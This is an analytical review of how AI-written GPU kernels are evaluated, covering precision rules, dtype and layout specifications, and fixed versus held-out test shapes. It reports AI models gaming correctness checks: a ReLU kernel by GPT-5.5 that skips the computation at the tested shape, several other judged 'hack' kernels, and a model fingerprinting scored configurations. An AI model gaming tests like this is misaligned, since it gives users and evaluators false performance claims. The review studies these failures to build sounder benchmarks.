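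Zhang and colleagues enabled TF32 for the PyTorch baseline and made the correctness tests stricter. GPT-5.5's average speedup over all problems fell from 1.43 under the standard protocol to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Part of the drop comes from the stricter tests, but on short sequences of operations the TF32 baseline alone lowered the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the tests then lowered it to 0.85.

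Zhang and colleagues argue that practitioners actually use TF32, which is a good reason to allow it in the baseline. But the models received KernelBench's standard prompt, and the change applied only to the evaluation. A model that kept full FP32 precision because the inputs were FP32 may have lost to a baseline with less precise arithmetic. In BF16, where PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on the same sequences of operations. An FP32 speedup is therefore hard to interpret unless the task specifies whether the kernel and the baseline may each use TF32.

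Without such a rule, the error tolerance determines whether a kernel can use TF32. Martínez and Sorensen tested five AI-written matrix multiplications in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU kernels whose multiplication instruction uses TF32 by default. All five failed at KernelBench's current tolerance of 0.0001 but passed at 0.001, the value that Zhang and colleagues use. Switching only that instruction to full FP32 made all five pass at 0.0001. An optimizer given only the task could not determine which version to write.

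A tolerance can't reliably enforce a precision rule, either. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), which checks the tests that other projects use to accept kernels, notes that matching outputs do not reveal which precision a kernel used. Searching the source code for signs of low precision is not much more reliable. Their search flagged 122 kernels. Li, Song and colleagues reviewed 19 of the flagged kernels that had passed their audit. In 16, the match was ordinary code for handling dtypes, in two it was in a comment, and in one it was a setting that permits TF32.

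#### Formats in production

FP32 is also not the usual format in deployed models. Of the 30 operators in Atrex-Bench, 19 use BF16, five use an 8-bit floating-point format, and two each use FP16, FP32 and 32-bit integers. One operator, a fused mixture-of-experts layer, appears in both BF16 and 8-bit versions. The benchmark compares each output with the reference at the declared dtype and uses a separate peak arithmetic rate for each format.

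The storage format changes the roofline too. For the running example at M = 1, the minimum time is 10 microseconds in BF16, 20 in FP32 and 5 with 8-bit numbers.

For quantized tensors in 8-bit and smaller formats, the task must specify the dtype, how many entries share a scale factor, and where the scale factors are stored. The kernel has to multiply the stored numbers by these factors to recover the intended values. For 4-bit weights, the task must also specify how two numbers are packed into each byte.

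### What to do with other inputs

If a kernel requires a BF16 matrix B with contiguous rows but receives a transposed view, it can raise an error, convert B to the required layout first, or run a more general fallback.

Raising an error takes little computation, since the program only compares a few numbers that describe the tensor. However, the caller's model stops unless it has code to handle the error. *Kernel Contracts* includes this option in its specifications. For example, its attention kernel supports vectors of 64, 128 or 256 numbers and must raise an error for any other length. If the kernel returns a wrong output for a length of 96 without raising an error, it violates the contract. The same clause would work for dtypes and strides.

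Conversion keeps the program running but takes time and memory. To copy a 4096 × 4096 matrix in BF16, the GPU has to read 33.6 megabytes and write the same amount, which takes at least 20 microseconds on an H100. This triples the minimum time of the multiplication at M = 1, from 10 microseconds to 30, and adds about 14% at M = 4096. If B holds fixed weights, the program can convert it once when the model loads, and the task then has to state whether the conversion time counts.

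Converting a dtype can also lose information. Converting BF16 to FP32 is exact, but converting FP32 to BF16 rounds most numbers. If the caller asked for FP32 for its precision, a silent conversion to BF16 loses that precision.

A fallback gives the right result without a copy, but someone has to write and test it, and the user may never notice that the fast kernel isn't running. A benchmark that times only the declared layout won't measure how slow the fallback is.

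Silent wrong output is worse than any of these. An error helps locate its cause, and a slow kernel still gives usable results. Wrong numbers pass into the next layer, and if the model's answers get worse, nothing traces the problem back to the kernel. This happens in ordinary software too. *Kernel Contracts* cites a comparison of hardware platforms in which about 1,700 out-of-bounds accesses raised errors on NVIDIA and Intel chips but returned a value on an AMD chip. In the same comparison, Huawei's software silently converted some tensors to a less precise format.

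For the running example, a declaration that covers these points could be quite short:

```
A     M × 4096       BF16   strides (4096, 1)   16-byte aligned
B     4096 × 4096    BF16   strides (4096, 1)   16-byte aligned
C     M × 4096       BF16   strides (4096, 1)   16-byte aligned
running totals       FP32
any other dtype or layout: raise an error
```

When M = 1, A has a single row, so its first stride has no effect, and a guard that requires that stride to be 4096 could reject a harmless input.

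### What dtype and layout tests have caught

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested 24 kernels, 15 correct and nine with a planted bug. Each kernel ran on 30 random cases in FP32 and 30 in FP16, with varying shapes, and Sarkar compared the results with a 64-bit reference. The tests caught all nine bugs and passed all 15 correct kernels, whereas a check at one fixed shape had accepted all 24. With two more kernels, one correct and one buggy, the results were the same on five types of GPU.

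This is weaker evidence for dtype tests than it may seem, because the bugs are mathematical mistakes, such as a missing square root, that would give wrong results in either format. One bug omits a factor of 0.5 from GELU, a common activation function, which doubles every output. KernelBench's tolerance should catch that on ordinary inputs, so the study's fixed-shape check was probably looser. The study also provides little evidence about layouts. Its test generator varied the strides, but the Python program that passed tensors to the kernels made them contiguous again. It also tested FP16 instead of BF16.

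Some of the 176 tasks in KernelBenchX require AI systems to write FP16, BF16 or 8-bit integer kernels, and an output must have exactly the right dtype before the evaluator compares any numbers. Six tasks require explicit quantization, five with 8-bit weights and inputs and one with 4-bit weights. Five AI systems attempted all six, and 10 of the 30 kernels compiled, but none was correct. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models don't treat the numerical rules as part of the computation. The operations themselves may also have caused some of the failures, since the tasks include attention, convolution and matrix multiplication, on which the same systems often failed without quantization. Dtype errors do seem to be common in general. In 36 of 352 revisions by one of the systems, the main change was a fix to a dtype or a conversion.

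Some evaluators lack an exact dtype check, even though such a check is simple. Li and colleagues studied six evaluators and found two kernels that each passed at least one of them despite returning FP16 where the task expected FP32.

Their audit also shows how a vague task limits testing, since an auditor can't fail a kernel on a transposed input unless the task specifies that transposed inputs are valid. The audit runs 16 tests per kernel, which can include other dtypes and layouts if the task supports them. For 62 kernels that at least one evaluator had accepted but that failed the audit's correctness tests, ten of the 16 planned tests were unsupported, so the audit used ordinary random inputs instead. None of the remaining tests changed the dtype or the layout.

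Layouts have received less attention than dtypes. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier review that criticized KernelBench for lacking non-contiguous inputs, but their hidden tests change only the input values. KernelGenBench is an exception, with a grid of shapes and strides.

PyTorch's own test suites are broader. *BackendBench*, from meta-pytorch, includes both OpInfo and a second collection of edge cases called FACTO. Its developers think a kernel that passes is probably correct enough to merge into PyTorch. BackendBench's speed tests use inputs recorded from 155 models, according to meta-pytorch's *TorchBench* page.

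Hammond and colleagues provide some evidence that OpInfo tests alone can miss failures on inputs from real models. Their system, TritorX, writes kernels for Meta's MTIA chip and tests them in five dtypes: BF16, FP16, FP32, and 32-bit and 64-bit integers. For 481 of 568 operators, it produced kernels that passed every applicable OpInfo test. There were more than 20,000 tests in total, a far larger suite than KernelBench's. Hammond and colleagues then ran such kernels on inputs recorded from four models during training. Depending on the model, 80.0% to 83.8% of the operators passed without revision. After TritorX revised the failing kernels using the recorded inputs, 87.3% to 100% passed. The recorded inputs could differ from OpInfo's in shapes and in other arguments, and the results don't separate these causes.

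## The view that the declared shape is the whole requirement

A KernelBench file contains one set of sizes, and the simplest reading is that a kernel has to be fast and correct only at those sizes. Ouyang and colleagues intended this reading, since they write that the two input functions specify "the exact input tensors that the kernel needs to handle". Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark is a stricter version of KernelBench, defend the rule most fully.

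A library has to handle whatever sizes its callers pass, but a programmer who writes a kernel for one layer of one model knows the sizes in advance and can fit the thread blocks, tiles, memory loads and on-chip storage to them. Zhang and colleagues consider this the main reason that hand-written kernels beat libraries. They argue that testing those kernels on other shapes in a benchmark would penalize the technique that makes them fast, and would measure robustness to shape changes instead of the quality of the optimization.

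Some people who run models reason similarly. The *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026), on a text-to-speech system, contrasts libraries tuned for generic matrix shapes with a service whose batches are small and come in a few sizes. Tuning for any other size would not help that service. However, its engineers take their sizes from the running service, whereas KernelBench's designers chose many of theirs because they were easy to time.

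### A loop of exactly 64 steps

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the argument with problem 92 from KernelBench's second level. The task applies a convolution with 64 output channels, then a normalization, two activation functions, an addition and a log-sum-exp. The log-sum-exp adds the exponentials of the 64 channel values at each position and takes the logarithm of the sum. PyTorch launches separate kernels for these steps and writes the intermediate results to memory.

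GPT-5.5's kernel, the earlier example of loop unrolling, fuses the five operations after the convolution. A single thread handles all 64 channels, applying all five operations to each value before moving to the next channel. The number 64 is written into the loop, so the compiler can unroll it completely. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues argue that a variable number of channels would cancel much of the benefit of the fusion.

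The example shows how specialization can help, but the 2.2× speedup over PyTorch doesn't measure how much it helped, because that would require a comparison with the same kernel using a variable loop bound. Part of the gain comes from fusion, which avoids writing intermediate results to memory whether or not the number of channels is fixed in advance. For a simpler elementwise program, *Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) found a dynamic kernel to be only 3.2% to 10.8% slower than specialized ones, though such a program probably gains less from unrolling.

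A model also has to use the sizes it receives, and a fixed-shape task doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) asked two open-weight models to write CUDA kernels for softmax, matrix multiplication and a fused convolution, each at ten input sizes. Every prompt contained the exact sizes, and some also told the model to pay attention to them, but the extra instruction made no measurable difference. The models kept choosing the same few tile sizes, block sizes and similar settings. For matrix multiplication, three values covered up to 78% of the kernels. These choices made kernels up to 1.76 times slower than better settings would have. GPT-5.5 evidently does use the sizes, at least sometimes.

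### Varying the values but not the shape

Zhang and colleagues let a kernel rely on the sizes of its inputs but not on their values. Their hidden tests keep every shape and run the kernel on the original random inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. Large values can expose overflow and accumulated rounding errors. Values near zero can expose mistakes in logarithms and divisions, and negative values expose kernels that work only on positive numbers. The tests change only floating-point tensors and leave zeros as they are, so a triangular matrix stays triangular. If a kernel fails any of these four tests, it counts as incorrect and is left out of the speed average. The evaluator times kernels only on the original values.

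On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of the seven models tested produced a kernel that passed the ordinary check but failed a hidden one. Of those problems, 26 were single operations, the category where the hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17 against KernelBench's original baseline. The change of sign caught the most failures.

Some of the failures were ordinary bugs. In one normalization kernel, GPT-5.5 computed the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula is mathematically correct but loses precision when the two terms are close. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs and reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

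#### The ReLU kernel

The best evidence for keeping the shape fixed is a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU. The task's input has 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, and every value lies between 0 and 1. In simplified form, the kernel does this:

```
def relu(x):
    if rows(x) == 4096 and columns(x) == 393216:
        return x                    # wrong if any value is negative
    return real_relu_kernel(x)
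```

Its reported speedup was 374, the highest in the benchmark. A roofline calculation would have shown that something was wrong. The tensor holds 1.6 billion four-byte numbers, and reading and writing them takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200 GPU used for the tests. PyTorch's ReLU has to move the same data, so a correct kernel cannot be much faster.

The kernel doesn't compute ReLU at the declared size but falls back to a correct ReLU at every other size, so tests at those sizes would miss the shortcut. Changing the sign of the inputs at the declared size exposes it. Zhang and colleagues take the fallback as a sign of deliberate cheating, since it would satisfy a checker that used other shapes. That inference is weak on its own, because a legitimate specialized kernel would also have a guard and a fallback, though its branch for the declared shape would compute ReLU.

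Zhang and colleagues say that exploiting the values has no legitimate justification because it gives wrong outputs on valid inputs. But a loop fixed at 64 also gives wrong outputs if an input with 65 channels is valid, so this argument only works once the task has defined which inputs are valid. A more practical reason to treat sizes and values differently is that sizes are much faster to check. A program can check a tensor's size by comparing a few integers before it launches the kernel, but it has to read all 1.6 billion numbers to check that none are negative, which takes about half as long as the ReLU.

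### The audit of 453 fast kernels

Zhang and colleagues then looked for shortcuts that the hidden tests had not caught. They selected the 453 kernels that passed all four tests and beat PyTorch with TF32 enabled. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, independently read each kernel's source code along with the reference program and the measured speed and memory use. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34 kernels as hacks, Claude alone flagged eight, both flagged six, and neither flagged the other 405. The researchers reviewed the six that both judges had flagged by hand and overruled the judges on two.

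| Task | Kernel written by | Speedup | What the kernel does | Researchers' ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | Kimi K2.6 | 8.3 | Matches targets to rows instead of columns | Hack |
| Cumulative product | GPT-5.5 | 4.3 | Stops a row when the product reaches zero | Hack |
| Problem 92 | GPT-5.5 | 2.2 | Processes at most 64 channels | Legitimate |
| Vision transformer | GPT-5.5 | 1.7 | Adds at most 128 products per output | Legitimate |
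| NetVLAD, a layer that summarizes features | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | Replaces the final normalization with a constant factor | Hack |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0 | Starts from zeros instead of random states | Hack |

The four hacks are 0.9% of the kernels, but another eight were also wrong, which brings the share to 2.6%. Only Claude flagged those eight. Zhang and colleagues describe them as incorrect simplifications of transposed convolutions, with errors small enough to pass.

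The researchers' ruling on the cumulative product is debatable. The kernel fills its output with zeros, multiplies the numbers in each row from left to right, and stops when the running product rounds to zero. On the test data, this happens within about the first 150 of the row's 32,768 numbers. Stopping there gives the right result unless an infinity or a NaN (the code for an undefined result) comes later in the row, because zero times any finite number is zero. The large speedup depends on the test data, but the kernel handles any row length and any finite values. In that respect, its domain is wider than that of the two kernels the researchers accepted.

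#### Errors that value tests miss

The hinge-loss kernel shows that a test at another shape can reveal an error at the declared one. The task has a 32,768 × 32,768 matrix of predictions and one target, either 1 or −1, for each column. For each prediction p and its column's target t, it computes 1 − p × t, replaces negative results with zero, and averages everything. The kernel mistakenly picks the target by row number. Because the matrix is square, both versions use every target equally often, and with random predictions the two averages are almost equal. With 100 rows and 200 columns, the faulty kernel would use only half of the targets, so its average would typically be off by about 0.03, well above the tolerance.

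Martínez and Sorensen found a more extreme case in KernelBench's softmax task. Softmax turns each row into positive numbers that add up to 1. The rows have 393,216 entries, so a typical correct output is about 0.0000025, while the tolerance is 0.0001. A kernel that writes only zeros therefore passes. It would also pass the four value tests, because even with inputs three times as large, no correct output can exceed about 0.00005. With much shorter rows, the correct outputs would be large enough for the zeros to fail.

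Martínez and Sorensen recommend testing every kernel with different dimensions. This need not conflict with the fixed-shape view, because the softmax and hinge-loss kernels are also wrong at the declared shape. Other sizes only make the errors easier to see. A benchmark could also catch the zeros at the declared shape by measuring each error relative to the expected output.

### Input-blind prompts

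Zhang and colleagues asked for new versions of the four kernels they had ruled to be hacks, using what they call input-blind prompts. They removed get_inputs(), get_init_inputs() and every variable that set a batch size, a dimension or a distribution of values. The model received only the Model class, with comments that named the dimensions without giving their sizes, such as (batch_size, sequence_length, input_size). It could still work out how many dimensions each tensor had and how the tensors combined, but it didn't know that the sequence length was 512 or that the values lay between 0 and 1. The new kernels were evaluated with the original file, and none contained the earlier shortcuts.

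This remedy conflicts with the argument for specialization, because the prompts hide the sizes too. A model cannot write a loop of exactly 64 steps if the prompt doesn't state that there are 64 channels. A prompt that listed the sizes, left out the code that generates the values, and required correct results for all finite values would fit Zhang and colleagues' position better. Their experiment hid sizes and values together, so it doesn't show whether hiding the values alone would have been enough. They also used the prompts on only these four tasks, since someone has to write the comments by hand.

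### What happens when the size changes

The judges and the researchers disagreed about the other two kernels because they applied different standards. The researchers had instructed the judges to consider whether a kernel would also work with sizes and values that the test did not use. By that standard, both kernels deserved their flags. The researchers themselves then asked only whether each kernel was correct for the stated problem. They add that a human CUDA engineer would use the same technique.

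If the size changes, neither kernel reports an error. The kernel for problem 92 skips every channel after the 64th. If 128 channels all held the same value, its result would be too low by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, but would not look unusual.

The vision transformer is a more awkward case for the fixed-shape view. Its test configuration sets the model's width, embed_dim, to 128, but the reference program's default is 512. The kernel adds up at most 128 products for each output. KernelBench's rules allow this because get_init_inputs() sets the width to 128. But someone who reused the kernel at the default width would get wrong answers with no warning, because it would leave out three quarters of every sum.

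The argument for fixed shapes therefore depends on making clear in the task that the shape is fixed. Ouyang and colleagues make this clear in their paper but not in the standard prompt they publish with it. In the prompt, they ask for custom kernels that give speedups and for code that is "fully functional", but never mention that a kernel may assume the sizes in get_inputs(). The one worked example adds two 1 × 128 tensors with a kernel that takes the number of elements as a variable, so it works at any size. A model that follows the example may write a general kernel and lose to a model that treats the sizes as guaranteed.

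A declared shape can change later. Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged many of the tensors for version 0.1, so a kernel that hard-coded an old size might no longer have been correct for the task of the same name.

#### A guard as a cheap repair

A guard would remove most of this danger without giving up the specialized code. For problem 92, it could look like this:

```
def problem_92(x):
    if output_channels == 64:
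        return fused_64(x)
    return reference(x)             # or raise an error
```

The program makes this comparison once per call, before it launches the kernel, so it adds very little to a running time of milliseconds. The loop still has exactly 64 steps, so the compiler can still unroll it. The existing PyTorch reference can serve as the fallback, so the programmer doesn't have to write one.

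Both kernels receive the true size. Inside its loop, the kernel for problem 92 stops if it runs out of channels, and the transformer kernel skips positions beyond the model's width. These checks protect against sizes that are too small but not sizes that are too large. A single check before the launch would catch both kinds of error, and the programmer could then remove the checks inside the loops.

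An evaluator could test the guard with one untimed run at another size, and accept either a correct result or an error. This would not penalize specialization, which is Zhang and colleagues' objection to testing other shapes, because a guarded kernel would never run its specialized code on the other size. The test wouldn't replace their value tests, because the ReLU kernel already has a guard and would pass.

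A guard is enough only if the task asks for speed at one shape. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied GPU tasks whose specifications explicitly require general code that reads its parameters at run time. For one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for d = 2, the value in every configuration scored during the search, and left a correct but slower path for other values. The kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting version on those configurations, but only 0.90 times as fast on a hidden one with d = 3. Gallego classifies this as fingerprinting, meaning code that recognizes the benchmark's configuration and treats it differently from other valid inputs. In a KernelBench task that fixed d at 2, the same code would be a specialized kernel with a proper fallback.

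## The view that a kernel must also work on shapes it was not shown

A programmer who replaces PyTorch's matrix multiplication with a faster kernel usually leaves the rest of the application unchanged. The application still calls the function with whatever sizes come up, all of which the original accepted. A kernel that works only at the benchmark's size is therefore not a full replacement, even if it is faster at that size.

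A speedup measured at one shape can also be misleading. Suppose a server spends 100 seconds on multiplications with the same 4096 × 4096 weights, 10 of them on calls with M = 4096 and 90 on calls with other values of M. A new kernel takes half as long at M = 4096 but 25% longer at every other value. A benchmark that tests only M = 4096 would report a speedup of 2, but the server's total time would rise to 117.5 seconds, with 5 seconds at M = 4096 and 112.5 at the other values.

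Defenders of fixed shapes can correctly point out that the speedup of 2 was claimed only for M = 4096, but that shape tends to go unmentioned once someone averages the speedups of 250 tasks into one number. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to KernelBench in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They consider it unsuitable for finding general-purpose kernels because it tests each task at a single configuration.

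A task can require a kernel to produce correct results on shapes it was not shown, to run fast on them, or both. A slow fallback can meet the correctness requirement but not the speed requirement. To check either one, the evaluator needs held-out shapes, which it keeps from the optimizer during the search and uses only for the final evaluation.

### Speed at new shapes in robust-kbench

Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI built the benchmark robust-kbench. Its tasks come mainly from a small network for recognizing handwritten digits (MNIST), the image model ResNet-18 and the language model Llama. Each task can have one configuration for timing and a longer list for checking correctness. For the backward pass of a linear layer, which computes the gradients used in training, the timing configuration has a batch size of 64, with 128 inputs and 10 outputs. The correctness list adds a batch size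 of 4 and layers with 4,096 inputs or outputs. A kernel has to match PyTorch at all the listed sizes, but the search optimizes its running time at only one.

In Lange and colleagues' system, several language models propose and revise kernels, and the evaluator tests 40 candidates per task on an H100. The researchers then measured how three of the finished kernels performed on shapes the search had not used.

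| Kernel | Speedup over ordinary PyTorch, tuned shape | Speedup over PyTorch's compiler, tuned shape | At new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 12.52 | 0.18 | Lost performance |
| Linear-ReLU (MNIST) | 2.65 | 5.58 | Lost performance |
| ResNet block | 2.49 | 2.59 | Kept its gains |

LayerNorm shifts and scales a group of numbers to have mean 0 and variance 1. The tuned kernel was 12.5 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, but compiled PyTorch was more than five times as fast as the tuned kernel. Compiled PyTorch was thus about 70 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, so ordinary PyTorch was probably unusually slow at this shape. If so, the tuned kernel's speedup would be smaller at shapes where ordinary PyTorch does better, even if the kernel performed just as well there.

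The kernel's code suggests another reason. It splits each group among as many as 1,024 thread blocks, adds up their partial sums in one launch, and normalizes the numbers in a second launch. This keeps the GPU busy when there are a few very long groups. Many short groups would keep it busy without the splitting, so the extra launch only adds time.

The correctness tests did not catch a bug in the same kernel. The kernel loads four 32-bit numbers at a time, starting from the beginning of each group. If each group has 4,097 numbers, the second group starts at a misaligned address and the load fails. The code has a loop for leftover numbers at the end of a group but does not handle a misaligned start. Testing several sizes does not expose the bug if all of them are multiples of four.

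The Linear-ReLU kernel multiplies two matrices, adds a bias and applies ReLU. It assigns each output entry to a group of 32 threads, which read a full row of each matrix. The kernel doesn't use tiles to reuse the numbers it loads, so it loads two for every multiplication, except where the GPU's caches save a load. This scheme has little overhead when the output has a few hundred entries, but it wastes memory bandwidth on a large layer.

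The ResNet block's kernel probably kept its gains because its design suits many sizes, rather than because the task is more complex, as Lange and colleagues describe it. The program calls PyTorch's library for the convolutions, and that library has to work at many sizes anyway. It replaces only the normalization, addition and ReLU that follow them, and fusing those steps saves memory traffic at any size. It loads four numbers at a time only if the number of pixels is a multiple of four and the input's address is aligned. Otherwise it loads them one by one.

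Three kernels are a small sample, and the experiment also gives some support to the argument for specialization. Lange and colleagues found that including the input shape in the prompt could make the kernels faster. They also write that improvements across the whole range of input shapes remain a challenge.

Testing more shapes also would not have fixed everything they found wrong with KernelBench. Their system's average speedup on KernelBench's first 200 tasks fell from 3.13 to 1.49 when they excluded tasks with flaws such as tiny outputs or inefficient baselines. On one of the excluded tasks, a kernel was 124 times as fast as PyTorch because it wrote a constant. The task averages all channels into one and then applies softmax, which always gives 1 for a single number. The shortcut is mathematically correct at every shape, so a held-out shape would not expose it.

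### How AgentKernelArena tests held-out shapes

AMD ran a much larger experiment that measured correctness as well as speed. Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernelArena*, gave AI coding agents 196 tasks of three types:

- In the 24 HIP-to-HIP tasks, the agent speeds up an existing kernel in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA.
- In the 148 Triton-to-Triton tasks, it speeds up an existing Triton kernel. Of these, 118 come from vLLM, a program for serving language models.
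- In the 24 PyTorch-to-HIP tasks, it writes a HIP kernel from scratch for the same 24 operators as in HIP-to-HIP.

The agent works in a folder with the source code and test scripts, and can compile, test and profile its kernel any number of times within an hour. Younesian and colleagues tested eight combinations of agent and model, such as Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and ran each three times on AMD's MI300X GPU.

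Each task can have several visible shapes. In a July 2026 post on AMD's blog, Younesian and colleagues walk through a task for RMS normalization, which divides each row of a matrix by its root mean square. The test script lists five shapes:

```
(32, 128)  (64, 512)  (128, 1024)  (256, 2048)  (512, 4096)
```

This list is a shape family of sorts, but a narrow one. All ten numbers are powers of two, and each matrix has four or eight times as many columns as rows, so a reader would have no reason to expect a row with 4,003 entries.

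For the held-out test, the researchers had Cursor Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 write eight new configurations for each task after reading its kernel and tests. The resulting 1,568 configurations fall into six categories.

| Category | Sizes |
|---|---|
| Boundary cases | A batch of 1, or a dimension equal to the kernel's block size |
| Scale-up | The largest dimension made at least two to four times larger |
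| Scale-down | Dimensions made at least two to four times smaller |
| Alignment stress | Primes and other sizes that are not powers of two, such as 37, 131 and 4003 |
| Asymmetric | Very unequal dimensions, such as M = 1 and N = 65536 |
| Production-realistic | Sizes from transformer workloads |

After the agent has finished, a script puts the same eight configurations into two copies of the task. One copy contains the original program and the other the agent's kernel. The evaluator compiles, checks and times both, which gives four possible outcomes for each task:

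| | Agent's kernel passes | Agent's kernel fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Original passes** | both_pass | opt_regression |
| **Original fails** | opt_improvement | both_fail |

The main measure is conditional correctness, the probability that the agent's kernel is correct given that the original is:

conditional correctness = both_pass ÷ (both_pass + opt_regression)

If the original passes on 20 of 24 tasks and the agent's kernel passes on 17 of those 20, conditional correctness is 85%. The other four tasks do not count because their held-out shapes may exceed what the original was designed for.

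For speed, Younesian and colleagues define a generalization gap from the mean speedups on the visible and held-out shapes:

Δ = (s_seen − s_unseen) ÷ s_seen

A speedup that falls from 2.0 to 1.5 gives a gap of 0.25, and one that rises gives a negative gap. The gap covers only tasks where both versions pass, so a kernel that fails at the held-out shapes has no effect on it.

The evaluator's ordinary correctness check requires a correct result at every configured shape. If the same rule applies here, a failure at one of the eight shapes is enough to fail a task. The rule helps the agent when the original fails, because a single configuration too large for the original would remove the task from the measure, even if the agent's kernel failed at the other seven.

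### Results for existing kernels and new ones

Agents that started from an existing kernel rarely broke it at the held-out shapes. Kernels written from scratch failed more often.

| Task type | Best mean speedup, visible shapes | Conditional correctness, range over the eight combinations | Speedup at held-out shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIP-to-HIP | 6.69 | 93.6–100% | Higher for several combinations, in one case by 23% |
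| Triton-to-Triton | 2.13 | 90.9–99.4% | Within 10% of the visible speedup |
| PyTorch-to-HIP | 6.89 | 59.7–90.3% | Higher, among kernels that passed |

Some of the failures are what this view predicts. For a feed-forward layer in PyTorch-to-HIP, Cursor with Opus 4.7 wrote a kernel that had a speedup of 9.6 but a buffer for only 32 rows, and it raised an error when given 64. In HIP-to-HIP, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 reached a speedup of 28.9 on a loss function, but its kernel allowed at most 32 channels and failed on a held-out configuration with 37. In a run of 24 tasks, a speedup of 28.9 adds 1.2 to the mean speedup, and this agent's mean over all runs was 6.69.

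Both kernels raised an error instead of returning wrong numbers, so they would pass a test that lets a specialized kernel refuse other sizes. AgentKernelArena counts the error as a failure because the original code returns a correct result at those sizes. Falling back to the original code would have been enough to pass, and for the loss function that code was already in the agent's folder. One Triton kernel by Claude Code failed without raising an error, returning results off by as much as 4.70 at a held-out shape.

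#### Kernels that never compiled

The lowest figure, 59.7%, probably exaggerates the effect of new shapes. It appears to belong to Cursor with GPT-5.4, for which Younesian and colleagues report 8 to 11 regressions among the 24 PyTorch-to-HIP tasks in each run. But about seven of its kernels per run did not compile, usually because the code connecting them to Python was missing or malformed. Conditional correctness requires only that the original passes, so a kernel that never worked at any shape still counts as a regression.

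For the agent with the largest drop in correctness at unseen shapes, compilation failures explain most of the drop. About 17 of its kernels compiled in each run, and 13 to 16 of those (76% to 94%) passed at the held-out shapes, which is much closer to the other results. Younesian and colleagues write that correctness drops by up to 40% at unseen configurations for kernels written from scratch, and they attribute this to hardcoded shapes.

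The highest PyTorch-to-HIP figure, 90.3% for Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, is below the lowest HIP-to-HIP figure, 93.6%, but one kernel per run failing to compile would be enough to explain the gap. The two hardcoded limits show that the problem is real, but a fairer estimate of its size would include only kernels that passed at the visible shapes.

#### Kernels that barely changed

An agent can also reach high conditional correctness by changing very little, because a kernel it hardly touches will keep working wherever the original did. Cursor with GPT-5.3-Codex had the best Triton-to-Triton result, 99.4%, but its speedup was 1.03 or less on three quarters of those tasks.

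HIP-to-HIP gives better evidence that speed and generality are compatible. Cursor with Opus 4.7 had no regressions there, even though a quarter of its kernels ran at least 5.7 times as fast as the originals at the visible shapes.

### Why an existing kernel helps

HIP-to-HIP and PyTorch-to-HIP use the same 24 operators, so they differ mainly in what the agent starts from. An existing kernel that handles many sizes already takes them as arguments and checks its boundaries, so an agent can change the thread blocks or widen the memory loads and leave that code in place. An agent that starts from PyTorch has to decide how large each buffer is and where each loop ends, and the only concrete sizes it has are those in the test file.

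Younesian and colleagues explain the HIP results in this way. They add that Triton encourages general code because its programs work on blocks of data. Triton kernels can still fail on unseen shapes, however. One agent's kernel worked only if the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model was a power of two, which was true of every visible shape.

The two task types also differ in the original that the agent's kernel is compared with. In HIP-to-HIP, the original is a kernel that AMD generated with the help of a language model and then reviewed by hand. If that kernel has a size limit, the agent's kernel can have the same limit without penalty. In PyTorch-to-HIP, the original is a PyTorch program that accepts almost any size, so the new kernel has to cover a wider input domain. This may account for some of the difference.

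Starting a search from a working kernel does not guarantee that the final kernel will be fast at other shapes. The search in robust-kbench also began with a working kernel, which a language model had translated from PyTorch, but two of the three final kernels still lost performance at new shapes.

### Changes since the paper

AMD has kept the held-out test as an optional step that the user starts by hand after a run, according to its *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026). The user can now choose Claude Code, Codex or Cursor to write the shapes, which stay out of the public code repository. The four outcomes and conditional correctness are the same as in the paper, and the summary also includes the share of the speedup that remains on the held-out shapes.

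The test does not yet cover all of the benchmark's new tasks. Version 0.2.0 has 397 tasks, including 33 new PyTorch-to-HIP tasks derived from KernelBench, according to AMD's *AgentKernelArena release notes* (2026). AMD's list of supported tasks includes the PyTorch-to-HIP tasks from the original source but not these 33. The new tasks require writing kernels from scratch, and hardcoded sizes seem most likely in tasks of this type.

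AMD's *What is AgentKernelArena?* (2026) also presents the platform as a source of rewards for training agents, based on compilation, correctness and speed in the ordinary run. Unless a developer adds results on held-out shapes to the reward, training will reward a kernel that handles at most 32 channels as much as an equally fast one that accepts any number.

Published comparisons have the same gap. Younesian and colleagues compare six agents on 44 tasks in their July post but give no results for held-out shapes. AMD's own agent, GEAKv3, reached an average speedup of 9.04x on 20 HIP kernels, but it is unclear how much of that would remain at other sizes.

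### Is the test fair to the optimizer?

The original program may not support every held-out shape, and it would be unreasonable to require the replacement to support shapes the original does not. Conditional correctness avoids this problem by treating the original program as the specification. Nobody has to write down the input domain, and an agent that is unsure whether a size is supported can run the original to check.

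The original kernel can be a poor specification, though, because it may handle a size by accident or fail at one it should handle. AMD's release notes mention a fix for inaccurate sums at large shapes in two tasks, InnerProd and MaskedLanguageModel, and both names appear in the paper's task list. If an original kernel was inaccurate at those shapes, the same inaccuracy in an agent's kernel would not have counted as a failure under the paper's measure.

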